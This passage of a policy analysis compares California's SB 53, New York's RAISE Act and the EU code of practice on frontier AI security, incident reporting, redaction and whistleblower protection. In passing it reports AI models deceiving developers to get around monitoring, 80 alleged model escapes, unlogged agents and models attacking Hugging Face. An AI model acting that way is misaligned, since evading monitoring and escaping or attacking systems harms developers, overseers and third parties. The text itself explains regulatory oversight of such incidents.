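California and the European Union already have disclosure rules for the largest developers, and New York's take effect in January 2027. The table compares the two state laws with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the AI Act's duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
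| Security | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights | Much the same | Set and meet a goal that covers at least non-state outsiders and insiders |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Redaction | Allowed for trade secrets, security and public safety, with reasons | Much the same | Full documents to the regulator, edited summaries to the public |

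SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law sets no minimum standard for their security, so a company that published modest protections and kept to them would comply.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a gap. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. A state could copy a company's best model and use it quietly for years without the company having to report the theft under either heading. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 escapes that Bonta alleges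 may therefore not have been reportable, even if they all happened.

Signatories to the EU code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if no one is hurt. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents from every company whose general-purpose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

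SB 53's redaction rule resembles the terms METR negotiated. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't have to show that version to an outside reader. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that gives the number of incidents without naming the companies involved.

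SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, within limits. Employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents may report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer outside the safety teams who noticed that nobody was logging a group of agents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking. Neither law offers much protection to someone who goes to a newspaper.

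The RAISE Act copies most of this. Its main addition is a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, a fifth of California's ordinary one. It also creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. But a company that reports three days after recognising an incident will often have to correct its account later. OpenAI took about a week just to discover that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

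Congress has three major proposals before it, but none had become law as of 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

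The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses access most directly because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers could not send them away, which answers the main complaint about METR's visits. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the evaluators would be new insiders who would have to be vetted as carefully as the staff who guard the weights.
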